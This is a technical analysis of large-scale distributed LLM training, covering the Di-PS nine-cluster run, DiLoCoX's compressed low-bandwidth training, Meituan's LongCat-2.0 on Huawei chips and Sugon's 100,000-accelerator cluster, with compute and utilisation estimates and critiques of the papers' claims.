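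Di-PS processed text 1.27 to 4.67 times as fast as synchronous DiLoCo. Much of this gain comes from not waiting for slower machines. If delays are spread evenly between zero and 100%, removing the wait should make training about 1.4 times as fast, and the gain is larger when machine speeds differ by a factor of eight.

Synchronous DiLoCo is therefore easy to beat on such hardware. A method that gives slow clusters fewer steps would be a stronger comparison. Cheng and colleagues had already published one, in which every worker trains for a fixed time, such as 600 seconds, before the exchange. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's report on a 300-billion-parameter model, also describes it. Li and colleagues tested neither this method nor Liu and colleagues' solution.

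Di-PS was 1.00 to 1.60 times as fast as plain asynchronous DiLoCo, which also doesn't wait. The advantage was greatest when one link was much slower than the rest, as one would expect from a central server. In a separate test with up to 16 clusters, Di-PS reached 98.3–98.8% of the speed the clusters would have had without communicating.

Evidence that the resulting models are as good is weaker. After training on 16 clusters, the models scored as follows:

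| Model and test | Data parallelism | Synchronous DiLoCo | Di-PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.0 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| 1 billion parameters, DROP (reading) | 31.8 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| 14 billion parameters, BBH (reasoning) | 69.4 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| 14 billion parameters, MMLU | 77.1 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, DROP | 70.3 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so the small model did barely better than guessing, and its scores are weak evidence about the training method. The larger model is Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. A short test on 128 chips could not bring a new model of that size to 77% on MMLU, so Li and colleagues almost certainly continued training the released version. The larger model's scores suggest that Di-PS doesn't damage a good model, but they don't show whether it can train one from scratch.

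### The 33-day run

The production run used five types of cluster, with chips that the paper doesn't name. The peak rate per chip and the exchange time below follow from its figures:

| Cluster | Number | Chips in each | Peak per chip (trillion operations per second) | Time for one exchange | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1,024 | 370 | 440 s | 3 in total |
| B | 1 | 896 | 370 | 437 s | 1 |
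| C | 1 | 1,472 | 224 | 237 s | 4 |
| D | 1 | 448 | 512 | 276 s | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2,176 | 220 | 347 s | 31 |

These add up to 10,112 chips. The paper gives the peak as both 10,112 and 10,122, but Li and colleagues used 10,112 in their conference slides, so 10,122 is probably an error.

The peak rates make it likely that at least part of the system uses Chinese chips, but they don't prove it. The rate for clusters A and B is close to the 376 trillion that Blablová and Rahman give for Huawei's Ascend 910B, and cluster D's matches that of one of the unnamed chips in H2. The paper's use of "NPU" doesn't show that the chips are Chinese, because Li and colleagues also apply the word to Nvidia's chips.

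The run's training compute was

6 × 10¹¹ × 2.3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The nine clusters together could theoretically perform 3.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 9.3 × 10²⁴ in 33 days. The run therefore used about 15% of that peak. This is a lower bound on utilisation, because not every cluster took part throughout. Multiplying each cluster's number of failures by its average time between failures implies that cluster D ran for about six days, and C and E for about four weeks. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 16%, and other absences could raise it further.

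Even so, the total is modest for so many chips. A single cluster of about 3,300 chips like those in cluster A could have done the same work in the same time at 40% utilisation. The run averaged about 807,000 tokens per second, seven times the speed of H2's best four-type mixture, but it used ten times as many chips to train a model with the same dimensions.

### The 6% overhead

In the abstract, Li and colleagues report "only 6% overhead compared to single-cluster training". The figure is accurate as a measure of communication. Clusters exchanged parameters about every two hours. For cluster A, the push took 195 seconds, the update 110 and the pull 135, for a total of 440 seconds, or 6.1% of two hours. The share is 3.3% for cluster C, which splits its model into more pipeline stages, so more of its machines can send at once.

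But nobody trained the 100-billion-parameter model on a single cluster for comparison. The 6% covers the time spent on each exchange. It excludes time spent waiting in the grace period and any extra training text the model may have needed because its copies drifted apart between exchanges. It also doesn't reflect utilisation inside each cluster, which may have been below 20%.

The links between the clusters and the server ran at 10 to 25 Gbps, but these appear to be speeds for individual machines, because cluster C sent its parameters faster than that. Even at two bytes per parameter, a push is 200 GB, and cluster C sent it in 60 seconds, or about 27 Gbps. A single 10 Gbps link would still have been tolerable, since each push or pull would have taken 160 seconds. Averaged over two hours, the traffic was less than half a gigabit per second per cluster, which matters for anyone trying to detect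 such a run. Di-PS doesn't compress the parameters beyond using 16-bit numbers, though other systems do.

The run was probably less asynchronous than the design allows. Li and colleagues report that the followers were idle more than 95% of the time, which leaves at most 72 minutes a day, or time for 39 updates at 110 seconds each. Nine clusters reporting separately every two hours would have needed 108 updates a day. Several clusters must therefore have shared most updates, which would make sense if the five identical ones tended to finish together. This made the run a less demanding test of asynchronous training than one would expect from the number of clusters.

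The paper doesn't give the number of inner steps per exchange or the distances between sites. If each cluster used batches of four million tokens, two hours would be about 160 steps. In tests on the small model, 64 and 128 steps worked equally well and larger numbers slowed learning. The paper calls the clusters geographically distributed, but its appendix on networks describes only the wiring inside them. Distance should matter little here, since even a very long fibre adds only milliseconds to an exchange that takes minutes.

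### Failures

Clusters often dropped out and returned. Each cluster sends the leader a regular signal (a heartbeat), and after three missed signals the leader removes it from the outer step while the others continue. A new or returning cluster downloads the latest parameters. To stop these arrivals and departures from skewing the training data, Li and colleagues split the dataset beforehand into far more pieces than there were clusters and gave each piece a representative mix of text.

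The clusters failed 41 times in 33 days. The most common cause was a breakdown in collective communication, which accounted for 17 failures. Cluster E, which was newly built, had 31 of the 41 failures. Multiplying the number of failures of each kind by their average recovery time gives a total downtime of about 49 hours, less than 1% of the nine clusters' combined time. If every failure had stopped all the chips, as it would in an ordinary synchronous run, those 49 hours would have been about 6% of the run. On this estimate, isolating failures saved roughly as much time as the exchanges added.

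Simulations in Decoupled DiLoCo support the general point. Dividing a run on 150,000 simulated chips into eight independent groups raised the share of useful working time from 88% to 98%.

The parameter server also failed four times. The leader restarts a failed follower from its last saved state, which took about three minutes on average. The one leader failure took 44 minutes to fix, mostly because the cluster management system was slow to detect it. Training inside the clusters can continue during such a failure, and only the exchanges stop.

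### How good the model was

Li and colleagues compared their model with three large open models from 2024, two from Meta and one from Alibaba:

| Test | Di-PS model (100B) | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 83.4 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.4 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge, in Chinese) | 83.5 | 68.8 | 89.5 | 73.7 |
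| DROP (reading) | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 72.0 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.3 | 83.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 93.2 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

The model beat the smaller Llama on all seven tests and the larger one on five, but Qwen2.5 beat it on five. These results are respectable for a 2024 model and rule out any major failure of the training method.

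The scores don't establish whether a single cluster would have produced a better model, because the four models also differ in their data and design. It is also unclear whether the nine-cluster run started from scratch. The pseudo-code begins with an "initial pretrained model", and the published loss curve covers only values from about 1.4 to 2.0, far below the loss of an untrained model. Neither is conclusive, because Li and colleagues may have taken the phrase from Liu and colleagues' pseudo-code, where it also appears, and the plot may leave out the first hours. If the model did have earlier training, that training contributed to its scores.

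The Google team made the missing comparison on smaller models, training dense models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters both by ordinary data parallelism and in eight loosely connected groups. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on vision tests with ordinary data parallelism, and 69.8 and 58.8 with the Google system. Like Di-PS, that system has a central server, a grace time and weights based on tokens, but it exchanges a small part of the model at every step, whereas Di-PS exchanges the whole model every two hours. The results make it more plausible that Di-PS loses little quality, but they do not establish this at 100 billion parameters.

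### Are many small clusters cheaper?

Li and colleagues argue that several small clusters can be better than one large one, even for a developer who could build either. They estimate that a single network for 10,000 chips needs about 400 switches with 128 ports each, while ten clusters of 1,000 chips need 240 in total, or 40% fewer.

Both figures are reasonable, but the saving depends on the choice of 10,000 chips as the total. In a standard two-layer network, each lower switch connects 64 chips and uses its other 64 ports to reach the upper layer. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 16 lower and 8 upper switches, so ten clusters need 240. The upper switches have 128 ports each, so two layers can serve at most 128 × 64 = 8,192 chips. A cluster of 10,000 is just over this limit, so it needs a third layer and about 393 switches in total. A cluster of 8,192 chips would need 192 switches, slightly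 fewer per chip than the small clusters. The saving therefore comes from avoiding the third layer, and a developer could get most of it with two clusters of 5,000.

A 6% overhead on 10,000 chips is equivalent to losing about 600 of them, in exchange for 160 fewer switches. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on chip and switch prices, which the paper doesn't give, and on how much the large cluster would lose to failures.

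The argument is much stronger for clusters that already exist. Li and colleagues had nine, with at least three types of chip, and could not have merged them into one fast network at any reasonable cost. In their slides, they cite data from the research institute Epoch AI showing that about 85% of AI clusters have fewer than 10,000 chips. An owner of several clusters can use them separately for everyday work and combine them for an occasional large run.

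## Training over ordinary 1 Gbps links: DiLoCoX and China Mobile

DiLoCoX is a version of two-stage optimisation for 1 Gbps links, about the speed of a good office internet connection. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *DiLoCoX* that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over such links 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism. However, they measured this in a short test on artificially slowed links, against an extremely slow baseline.

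### Fitting the model into each group

The original DiLoCo and its open-source version, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), use only data parallelism, so every chip has to hold the whole model. A 107-billion-parameter model takes up 214 GB at two bytes per parameter, but each chip in this test had 40 GB.

DiLoCoX therefore runs a pipeline inside each group of chips. Each chip holds a few layers and the matching parts of the inner and outer optimisers. After a round of local training, it averages its changes only with the chips that hold the same layers in other groups. This spreads memory use evenly across the chips, whereas OpenDiLoCo stores the outer optimiser on one chip in each server.

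### Exchanging during the next round

In a ring of three groups, each group sends four numbers for every three parameters. For 107 billion parameters, that is 143 billion numbers per exchange, or 571 GB at 32 bits each. At 1 Gbps, the transfer takes 76 minutes. Qi and colleagues use an example in which a round has 500 local steps of one second each, so the chips would train for about 8 minutes and then wait more than an hour.

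DiLoCoX shortens the wait by training during the exchange. For example, the changes from round 5 cross the link during round 6 and enter the shared model only when round 6 ends. Each round then takes as long as training or the exchange, whichever is slower, instead of the two combined. The drawback is that the model always receives changes that are one round old. Qi and colleagues assume that the changes differ little from one round to the next.

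DiLoCoX also has to send less data, because even with the delay, a 76-minute exchange can't fit inside 8 minutes of training.

### Compression and its errors

DiLoCoX compresses the changes in two ways. The first is a low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two thinner ones. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million entries, while two thinner tables of rank 2,048 have 34 million in total. The second is quantisation, which rounds each number to one of 16 levels so it needs only 4 bits.

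| What each of three groups sends | Data | Time at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| Every number at 32 bits | 571 GB | 76 minutes |
| Every number at 16 bits | 285 GB | 38 minutes |
| Half as many numbers at 4 bits | 36 GB | 5 minutes |

The compressed exchange fits inside the 8-minute round. The two compression steps shrink 16-bit data by a factor of eight, and exchanging only once every 125 training steps reduces traffic by a further factor of 125. *DiLoCoX*, a page on the website of 0G, which co-wrote the paper, wrongly credits the full 1,000-fold reduction to the two compression steps.

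Compression also matters less on faster links. At the 70 Gbps that China Mobile reached over 5,000 km, even the 571 GB would take only 65 seconds. With two-hour rounds, as in Di-PS, the uncompressed exchange could finish within the delay even at 1 Gbps.

Rounding loses information, so DiLoCoX stores the missing part in an error buffer and adds it to the next exchange. Suppose two groups compute changes of 1.0 and 0.6, and compression rounds them to 1.0 and 0.5. Their average is then 0.75 instead of 0.8. In the usual method, described in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), each group stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent. The buffers would hold 0 and 0.1, which average to the missing 0.05.

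The pseudo-code for DiLoCoX instead subtracts the shared average from each group's own change, which leaves 0.25 and −0.15. These also average 0.05, so the overall correction is the same. But the buffers also contain the differences between the groups, which can build up over many rounds and make the numbers harder to compress accurately.

DiLoCoX is also supposed to adapt during training. Qi and colleagues expect the changes to become simpler over time, so the system lowers the rank and adjusts the number of local steps, *H*, to match:

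H = H₁ × (r₁ − r) / r₁

Here *H₁* and *r₁* are the starting values, and *r* is the average rank over the last five exchanges. The formula can't be right as printed, because it gives zero local steps if the rank hasn't fallen. Multiplying *H₁* by *r*/*r₁* would make more sense, since a message half as large can be sent in the time taken by half as many local steps.

The convergence proof has a similar problem. It puts the relative squared error of compression at

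ω² = 1 − (r/d) × 2^(−q)

where *d* is the size of the data and *q* is the number of bits. According to this formula, sending more bits *increases* the error. The proof also concludes that compression is nearly harmless when ω² is close to zero, but with 4 bits and a rank of a quarter of *d* the formula gives 0.98. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theory.

### The test on 160 chips

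Qi and colleagues used 20 servers, each with eight Nvidia A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The model used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 design with 78 layers instead of 80. They trained it for 4,000 steps with each method on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words.

The researchers emulated the slow links with a Linux tool that capped data-parallel traffic between servers at 1 Gbps. The test involved no long-distance connections, Chinese chips or mixture of chips. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists the problems that real links between institutions add, including unreliable connections, firewalls and incompatible software. OpenDiLoCo's developers had already trained a smaller model over real links between two continents.

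| Method | Loss after 4,000 steps | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| AllReduce after every step | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without delayed exchange | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |
| CocktailSGD, an earlier compression method | 5.23 | 2,427 |

The 357-fold speedup compares DiLoCoX's 3,728 tokens per second with 10.4 for ordinary AllReduce over the same throttled links, a setup nobody would choose for training. The paper's conclusion wrongly describes this as a comparison with a centralised cluster, which would have a fast internal network. DiLoCoX used only about 5% of its 160 chips' peak computing capacity. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would process about 31,000 tokens per second, roughly eight times as many.

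Most of the speed-up came from exchanging less often. One exchange every 125 steps could raise AllReduce's speed to at most 1,300 tokens per second, and DiLoCoX without compression reached 1,168. Adding compression made training 3.2 times as fast. The speed-up also depends heavily on model size. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 16 chips, DiLoCoX was 32 times as fast as AllReduce.

Qi and colleagues understate the drop in quality when they call it negligible. The increase in loss from 3.90 to 4.20 raises perplexity from about 49 to 67. Compression added 0.18 to the loss, more than the 0.05 added by the delay, which also made training 70% faster.

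The comparison with other low-communication methods is also weak, because Qi and colleagues set them all to the same total reduction in traffic. OpenDiLoCo had to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps between exchanges, so it made only eight exchanges in the test, while DiLoCoX made 32. CocktailSGD had to cut traffic by a factor of 500 on that model and 1,000 on the larger one, although its developers had claimed good results only up to a factor of 117.

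### How much training this was

This was a test of speed and early convergence, not a full pre-training run. At 3,728 tokens per second, processing the 2.3 trillion tokens used in the Di-PS run would take almost 20 years.

The paper doesn't give the batch size, the number of groups or the total tokens, but AllReduce's speed allows a rough estimate. If two groups exchanged 16-bit gradients over one 1 Gbps link, each step took about 1,700 seconds. At 10.4 tokens per second, a step then covered about 18,000 tokens, and 4,000 steps covered 71 million, which DiLoCoX would have processed in a little over five hours. More groups or 32-bit gradients could raise the total to about 285 million tokens, and separate links for each server would lower it. Batches this small would also help explain the low utilisation, because they leave much of a long pipeline idle.

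On the central estimate, the run used

6 × 1.07 × 10¹¹ × 7.1 × 10⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or about one 30,000th of the Di-PS run. Even a full month at the measured speed would have reached only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The losses also suggest that the large model had barely begun to learn. After 4,000 steps of DiLoCoX, its loss was 4.20, compared with 4.27 for the model with 1.3 billion parameters. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a well-trained model 80 times larger should have a much lower loss. Qi and colleagues report no benchmark scores.

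### Better ways to hide the exchange

Both the overlap and the 4-bit compression had appeared in earlier work. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) had described full overlap four months earlier. Streaming DiLoCo, also from Google DeepMind, had combined partial overlap with 4-bit numbers. DiLoCoX mainly added the pipeline inside each group, low-rank compression and a test on a much larger model.

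Later work suggests that its form of delay can do more harm than the 0.05 measured in the short test. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, compared several methods on models with up to 500 million parameters. One of them, Delayed DiLoCo, applies changes that are one round old, as DiLoCoX does. With four groups and 30 local steps per round, the 500-million-parameter model gave these results:

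| Method | Changes that enter the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | The current round's, after a wait | 2.557 |
| LACCO | Recent changes from two alternating versions of the model | 2.561 |
| Eager DiLoCo | The group's own current change and the others' previous ones | 2.576 |
| Delayed DiLoCo | Every group's previous change | 2.675 |

LACCO keeps two versions of the model and trains one while sending the other's changes over the link. This needs more memory but avoids nearly all of the quality loss. At 1 Gbps, a round took 53 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for ordinary DiLoCo.

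The delay did more harm when rounds were longer. For a model with 134 million parameters, Delayed DiLoCo's loss rose from 3.040 with five local steps per round to 3.201 with 75. DiLoCoX used 125. The tested models were much smaller than DiLoCoX's 107-billion-parameter model, and the tests didn't include compression. But Kopyshevskiy and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so their results are better evidence about finished models than a 4,000-step run on a very large one.

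Another limitation of DiLoCoX is that each group needs enough chips in one place to hold the whole model. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) addresses this by compressing the traffic between pipeline stages as well, so that one copy of the model can span slow links. The estimated utilisation for a 70-billion-parameter model in four stages is more than 97% at 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps, but the training tests used models of only 178 million and 512 million parameters.

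### Who did the work, and whether it was first

Six of the paper's nine authors, including the lead and corresponding author, work at a China Mobile software subsidiary in Suzhou. The other three work at Zero Gravity Labs (0G Labs), an AI and blockchain company. The paper doesn't specify who owned the chips or who built which part, but the author list suggests China Mobile did at least half the work.

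0G Labs has done most of the publicity for the paper. 0G Labs (2025) announced it as a collaboration with China Mobile and a breakthrough in decentralised training. In a press release the following March, 0G Labs (2026) claimed to have trained "the largest decentralized AI model on record" over ordinary internet connections. It also called the research peer-reviewed, but cited only a preprint server, which doesn't peer-review papers. On its website, 0G more accurately calls the run a proof of concept and acknowledges that the 1 Gbps links were simulated.

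Qi and colleagues claim more narrowly that, to their knowledge, DiLoCoX was the first decentralised training framework successfully applied to a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Whether this is true depends on what "decentralised" means. Google and OpenAI had already split the training of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 between data centres, and both models probably have more than 107 billion parameters, though neither company has published the number. DiLoCoX may well have been the first published test of two-stage optimisation at this size, but there is no evidence that its servers were at separate sites, so it cannot be called the first training of such a model across sites.

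Parameter count is also a poor measure of what DiLoCoX achieved. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised pre-training runs up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and DiLoCoX isn't among them.

### The promised retraining

In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun to retrain the 107-billion-parameter model in public and would release the parameters, intermediate versions and test results. It does not appear to have released them by early December.

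The company has released smaller models instead. *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (0G Labs, 2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. 0G Labs made it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. The model's successor, launched on 3 December, also has 35 billion parameters, according to *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026). Riley calls the model from May the company's first in-house model and doesn't mention the 107-billion-parameter one.

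No independent group appears to have replicated the DiLoCoX experiment. The most useful replication would be a much longer run over real links, with a single-site run on the same data for comparison.

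## Large single-site clusters of Chinese chips: LongCat-2.0 and Sugon 8000

The main alternative to mixing chips or joining sites is to put many Chinese chips of one type at one site. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it trained on more than 50,000 chips. Training it took about seven times as much computation as the nine-cluster Di-PS run. In July the supercomputer maker Sugon completed Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, but no developer appears to have published a large language model trained on it.

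### What a supernode does

In an ordinary cluster, fast links connect the accelerators inside each server, and a slower network connects the servers. A supernode extends the fast links to dozens to thousands of accelerators, so that software can treat them as one machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. Sugon's scaleX puts 640 accelerators in one cabinet, according to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*. Almost every major computing vendor showed a supernode at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

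Supernodes are especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. Developers usually spread the experts (the parts of a layer that only some tokens use) across many chips, which is called expert parallelism. In each of these layers, the chips send every token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Like the communication in tensor parallelism, this exchange happens many times per training step and can delay the computation.

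*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) shows how much time communication takes on Huawei hardware. Its developers trained a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 384 Ascend 910C cards, the number in one CloudMatrix384 supernode. The chips spent 65.1% of each step computing and 31.4% waiting for communication. Sending tokens to experts took 19.5% of the step, even over a supernode's fast links. Utilisation was 19.1%.

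A supernode makes up for weak chips by using more of them. Each 910C card contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and delivered 135 trillion operations per second in this test, or about 67 trillion per die. Nvidia's H100 reached 368 trillion and its newer GB300 1,233 trillion when training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 685 billion parameters, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The 384 Huawei cards therefore did about as much work as 141 H100s or 42 GB300s. The Huawei and Nvidia tests trained different models, and Nvidia's software is more mature, so the gap doesn't reflect hardware alone. It still roughly indicates how many extra chips a Chinese developer has to buy, power and connect. Copper cables carry such fast signals only a few metres, so a supernode that fills several cabinets also needs many optical links.

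Better software can narrow the gap. Zhao (2026), in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*, reports that a team in Shenzhen, working with Huawei, adapted the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910C chips at more than 30% utilisation. The training ran for over 1,500 steps without interruption. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which appears to describe the same project, identifies the machine as a CloudMatrix384 system. However, this was post-training, which changes an existing model and usually takes far less computation than creating one. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that DeepSeek had used Chinese chips only to serve the model.

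### How much training LongCat-2.0 took

Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch. The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports the company's claim that this is the first trillion-parameter model trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Meituan did not publish a technical report. *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026), a detailed review by a software company, found only a launch post and a model card. The figures for the run therefore come from Meituan, and no outside group appears to have checked them.

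| Quantity | Meituan's figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | About 48 billion on average, ranging from 33 to 56 billion |
| Training text | More than 35 trillion tokens |
| Chips | More than 50,000 |
| Speed | More than 1 trillion tokens per day |
| Duration | More than a month |

The number of active parameters varies because some of the experts do no computation, and the model can save work by sending easy tokens to them. The figures for text, speed and duration agree, since 35 trillion tokens at 1 trillion per day take 35 days. Yang (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives "more than 30 trillion" tokens, which is less precise but consistent with 35 trillion.

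With 48 billion active parameters, the training compute was

6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, so the true total is probably a little higher. With 30 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10²⁴.

Copies of the model card give different amounts of chip time. *LongCat-2.0*, an early copy, gives "millions of accelerator-hours", while Nugraha quotes "millions of accelerator-days". Running 50,000 chips for 35 days comes to 1.75 million accelerator-days, or 42 million accelerator-hours, so both phrases fit Meituan's other figures.

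### Whose chips Meituan used

News reports differ on whether Meituan identified its chip supplier, partly because Meituan published different accounts in Chinese and English. Nugraha found that Meituan didn't name a chip maker or describe the chips as Chinese in its English launch post. Shen reports that Meituan also named no supplier in its Chinese post on WeChat, but mentioned using HCCL, Huawei's communication library.

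That mention is strong evidence that the chips were Huawei's. The launch post also describes supernodes of up to 48 machines, which at eight accelerators per machine would hold 384 accelerators, the same number as a CloudMatrix384. *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Shuzhi Qianxian, reports that the 50,000 chips were Ascends but does not name its source. Meituan never named the chip maker, but it was almost certainly Huawei.

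The exact chip is less certain. Many commentators have concluded that it is the 910C. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the launch post, correctly describes this as an inference. The size of the supernodes supports that inference.

It is also unclear whether Meituan counted cards or dies. According to the launch post, as quoted by Nugraha, each device has "significantly less" memory than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800. A 910C card has 128 GB, but each of its two dies has only 64 GB. If "device" means a die, and Meituan counted its 50,000 chips the same way, the cluster had about 25,000 cards.

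Whether Meituan counted dies or cards makes a large difference to utilisation, for which it gives only relative improvements. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP by 50,000 chips and 35 days gives 67 trillion operations per chip per second. *HyperParallel-FSDP*'s results imply a peak of about 353 trillion per die, or 706 trillion per card. Utilisation was therefore about 19% if Meituan counted dies and 9% if it counted cards. The first figure nearly matches the 19.1% that *HyperParallel-FSDP* reports for the much smaller test, which makes it more plausible.

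Meituan doesn't appear to have said where the chips are. Tabbit describes supernodes joined by RoCE, a form of RDMA over Ethernet that is common inside data centres. It lists no method for training across distant sites. Both details are consistent with a single site. But Shen quotes Meituan as referring to "large-scale clusters" in the plural, so the chips may have been in several buildings.

### Fitting the model onto the chips

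LongCat-2.0's parameters take up 3.55 TB at two bytes each, according to Nugraha. They would fill 56 devices with 64 GB of memory each. Training usually takes four to ten times as much memory, so one full copy of the model with its working data needs 14 to 36 TB. A supernode of 384 cards has about 49 TB, so it can hold the whole copy and keep the most frequent traffic on its fast links. Tabbit reports that using supernodes raised training speed by about 30%.

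Meituan divided the work in six ways. It used data, tensor, pipeline, expert and context parallelism (the last splits long texts between chips), and it divided a lookup table with 135 billion parameters separately. The table stores information about sequences of up to five tokens. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so the table adds to the model's size but very little to its training compute.

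LongCat-2.0 also uses a layer design from its predecessor, LongCat-Flash. A shortcut in each layer lets the chips do other work while tokens travel to their experts (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025). This is particularly useful on hardware where sending tokens takes a fifth of the step.

### Errors and failures

At this scale, some chips will break down and others will produce wrong numbers without warning. Wrong numbers are harder to catch because even working chips don't always give identical results. Rounding makes a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can change between runs even on the same chip.

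Meituan therefore wrote deterministic operators, which always add in the same order. Engineers can repeat a calculation and compare every bit of the result, and any difference points to a fault. Tabbit also describes additions arranged as a tree, in which the chips add numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs until one total remains. For 1,024 numbers, rounding then affects each number only ten times, instead of up to 1,023 times for the first number when a chip adds them one at a time. The system also looks for flipped bits, which are binary digits that a hardware fault has changed.

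Yang describes three measures for dealing with breakdowns: better handling of HCCL errors, automatic recovery, and the ability to add or remove chips while training continues. Meituan says these measures cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70%. It gives no absolute number, so its failures can't be compared with the 41 that Li and colleagues counted in the Di-PS run. A large percentage cut could also mean that the cluster was very unreliable at first.

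The model card also states that the run had no "rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". In a rollback, engineers return to an earlier saved version of the model because training has gone wrong. They may also reload a recent saved version after a chip breaks, so Meituan is presumably referring only to problems with the learning itself. If that claim is accurate, it is good evidence that the chips' arithmetic was reliable enough for a very long run. Zhao reports that the LongCat team accepts that its individual chips trail the world's best, but considers them numerically accurate enough to train large models.

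The finished model is competitive, though not among the very strongest of its time. Nugraha lists a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Of the other nine tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was ahead in all but three of those where Nugraha could compare the two models' scores. LongCat-2.0 scored 90.0 to Claude's 86.0 in instruction following, and one of the other two exceptions was Meituan's own test. Meituan ran most of LongCat-2.0's tests itself, but outsiders can test the model too. The company released the parameters on 6 July with code for running it on Chinese chips, according to Phoenix Tech's *美团开源万亿参数大模型LongCat-2.0，同步开放国产卡推理代码* (2026).

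### Sugon 8000

Sugon, also known as Dawning Information Industry, built its cluster in Zhengzhou in stages. It showed a scaleX system with 10,240 accelerators in December 2025 and had 60,000 running in Zhengzhou by April. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* gives 10 July as the completion date for the 100,000-card version.

Sugon says Chinese suppliers made every key component, according to Zhang's *China launches domestically developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster* (2026). ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) mentions six types of core chip that Sugon developed itself, and scaleFabric, which it describes as China's first home-grown RDMA network. None of these accounts names the accelerator. Sugon had not published full specifications when the cluster opened, according to Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales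 en un superclúster*.

Two other claims allow an estimate of its speed. Pandaily puts the 10,240-card scaleX at over 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 490 trillion per card. At that rate, 100,000 cards would reach about 4.9 × 10¹⁹. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* quotes an engineer who said one second of the cluster's peak work would take all of humanity 200 years. Eight billion people each doing one calculation per second would do about 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations in 200 years.

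The close match suggests that both claims rest on the same figure, but neither source gives the precision of the arithmetic, and chips usually work much faster with lower-precision numbers. If the figure applies to the 16-bit numbers common in training, Sugon 8000 could do a run the size of LongCat-2.0's in about 12 days at 20% utilisation. The run would probably take longer if the figure applies to 8-bit numbers.

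The machine fits 1,500 tonnes of hardware and 1,600 km of cable into 2,000 square metres. It gives off about as much heat as burning 12 tonnes of coal an hour, according to Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware*. For standard coal, that is almost 100 megawatts, or about one kilowatt per accelerator. Sugon submerges the boards in a liquid that boils at around 50°C and carries the heat away. Global Times reports that cooling and other overheads add less than 4% to the computers' electricity use.

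### What runs on it

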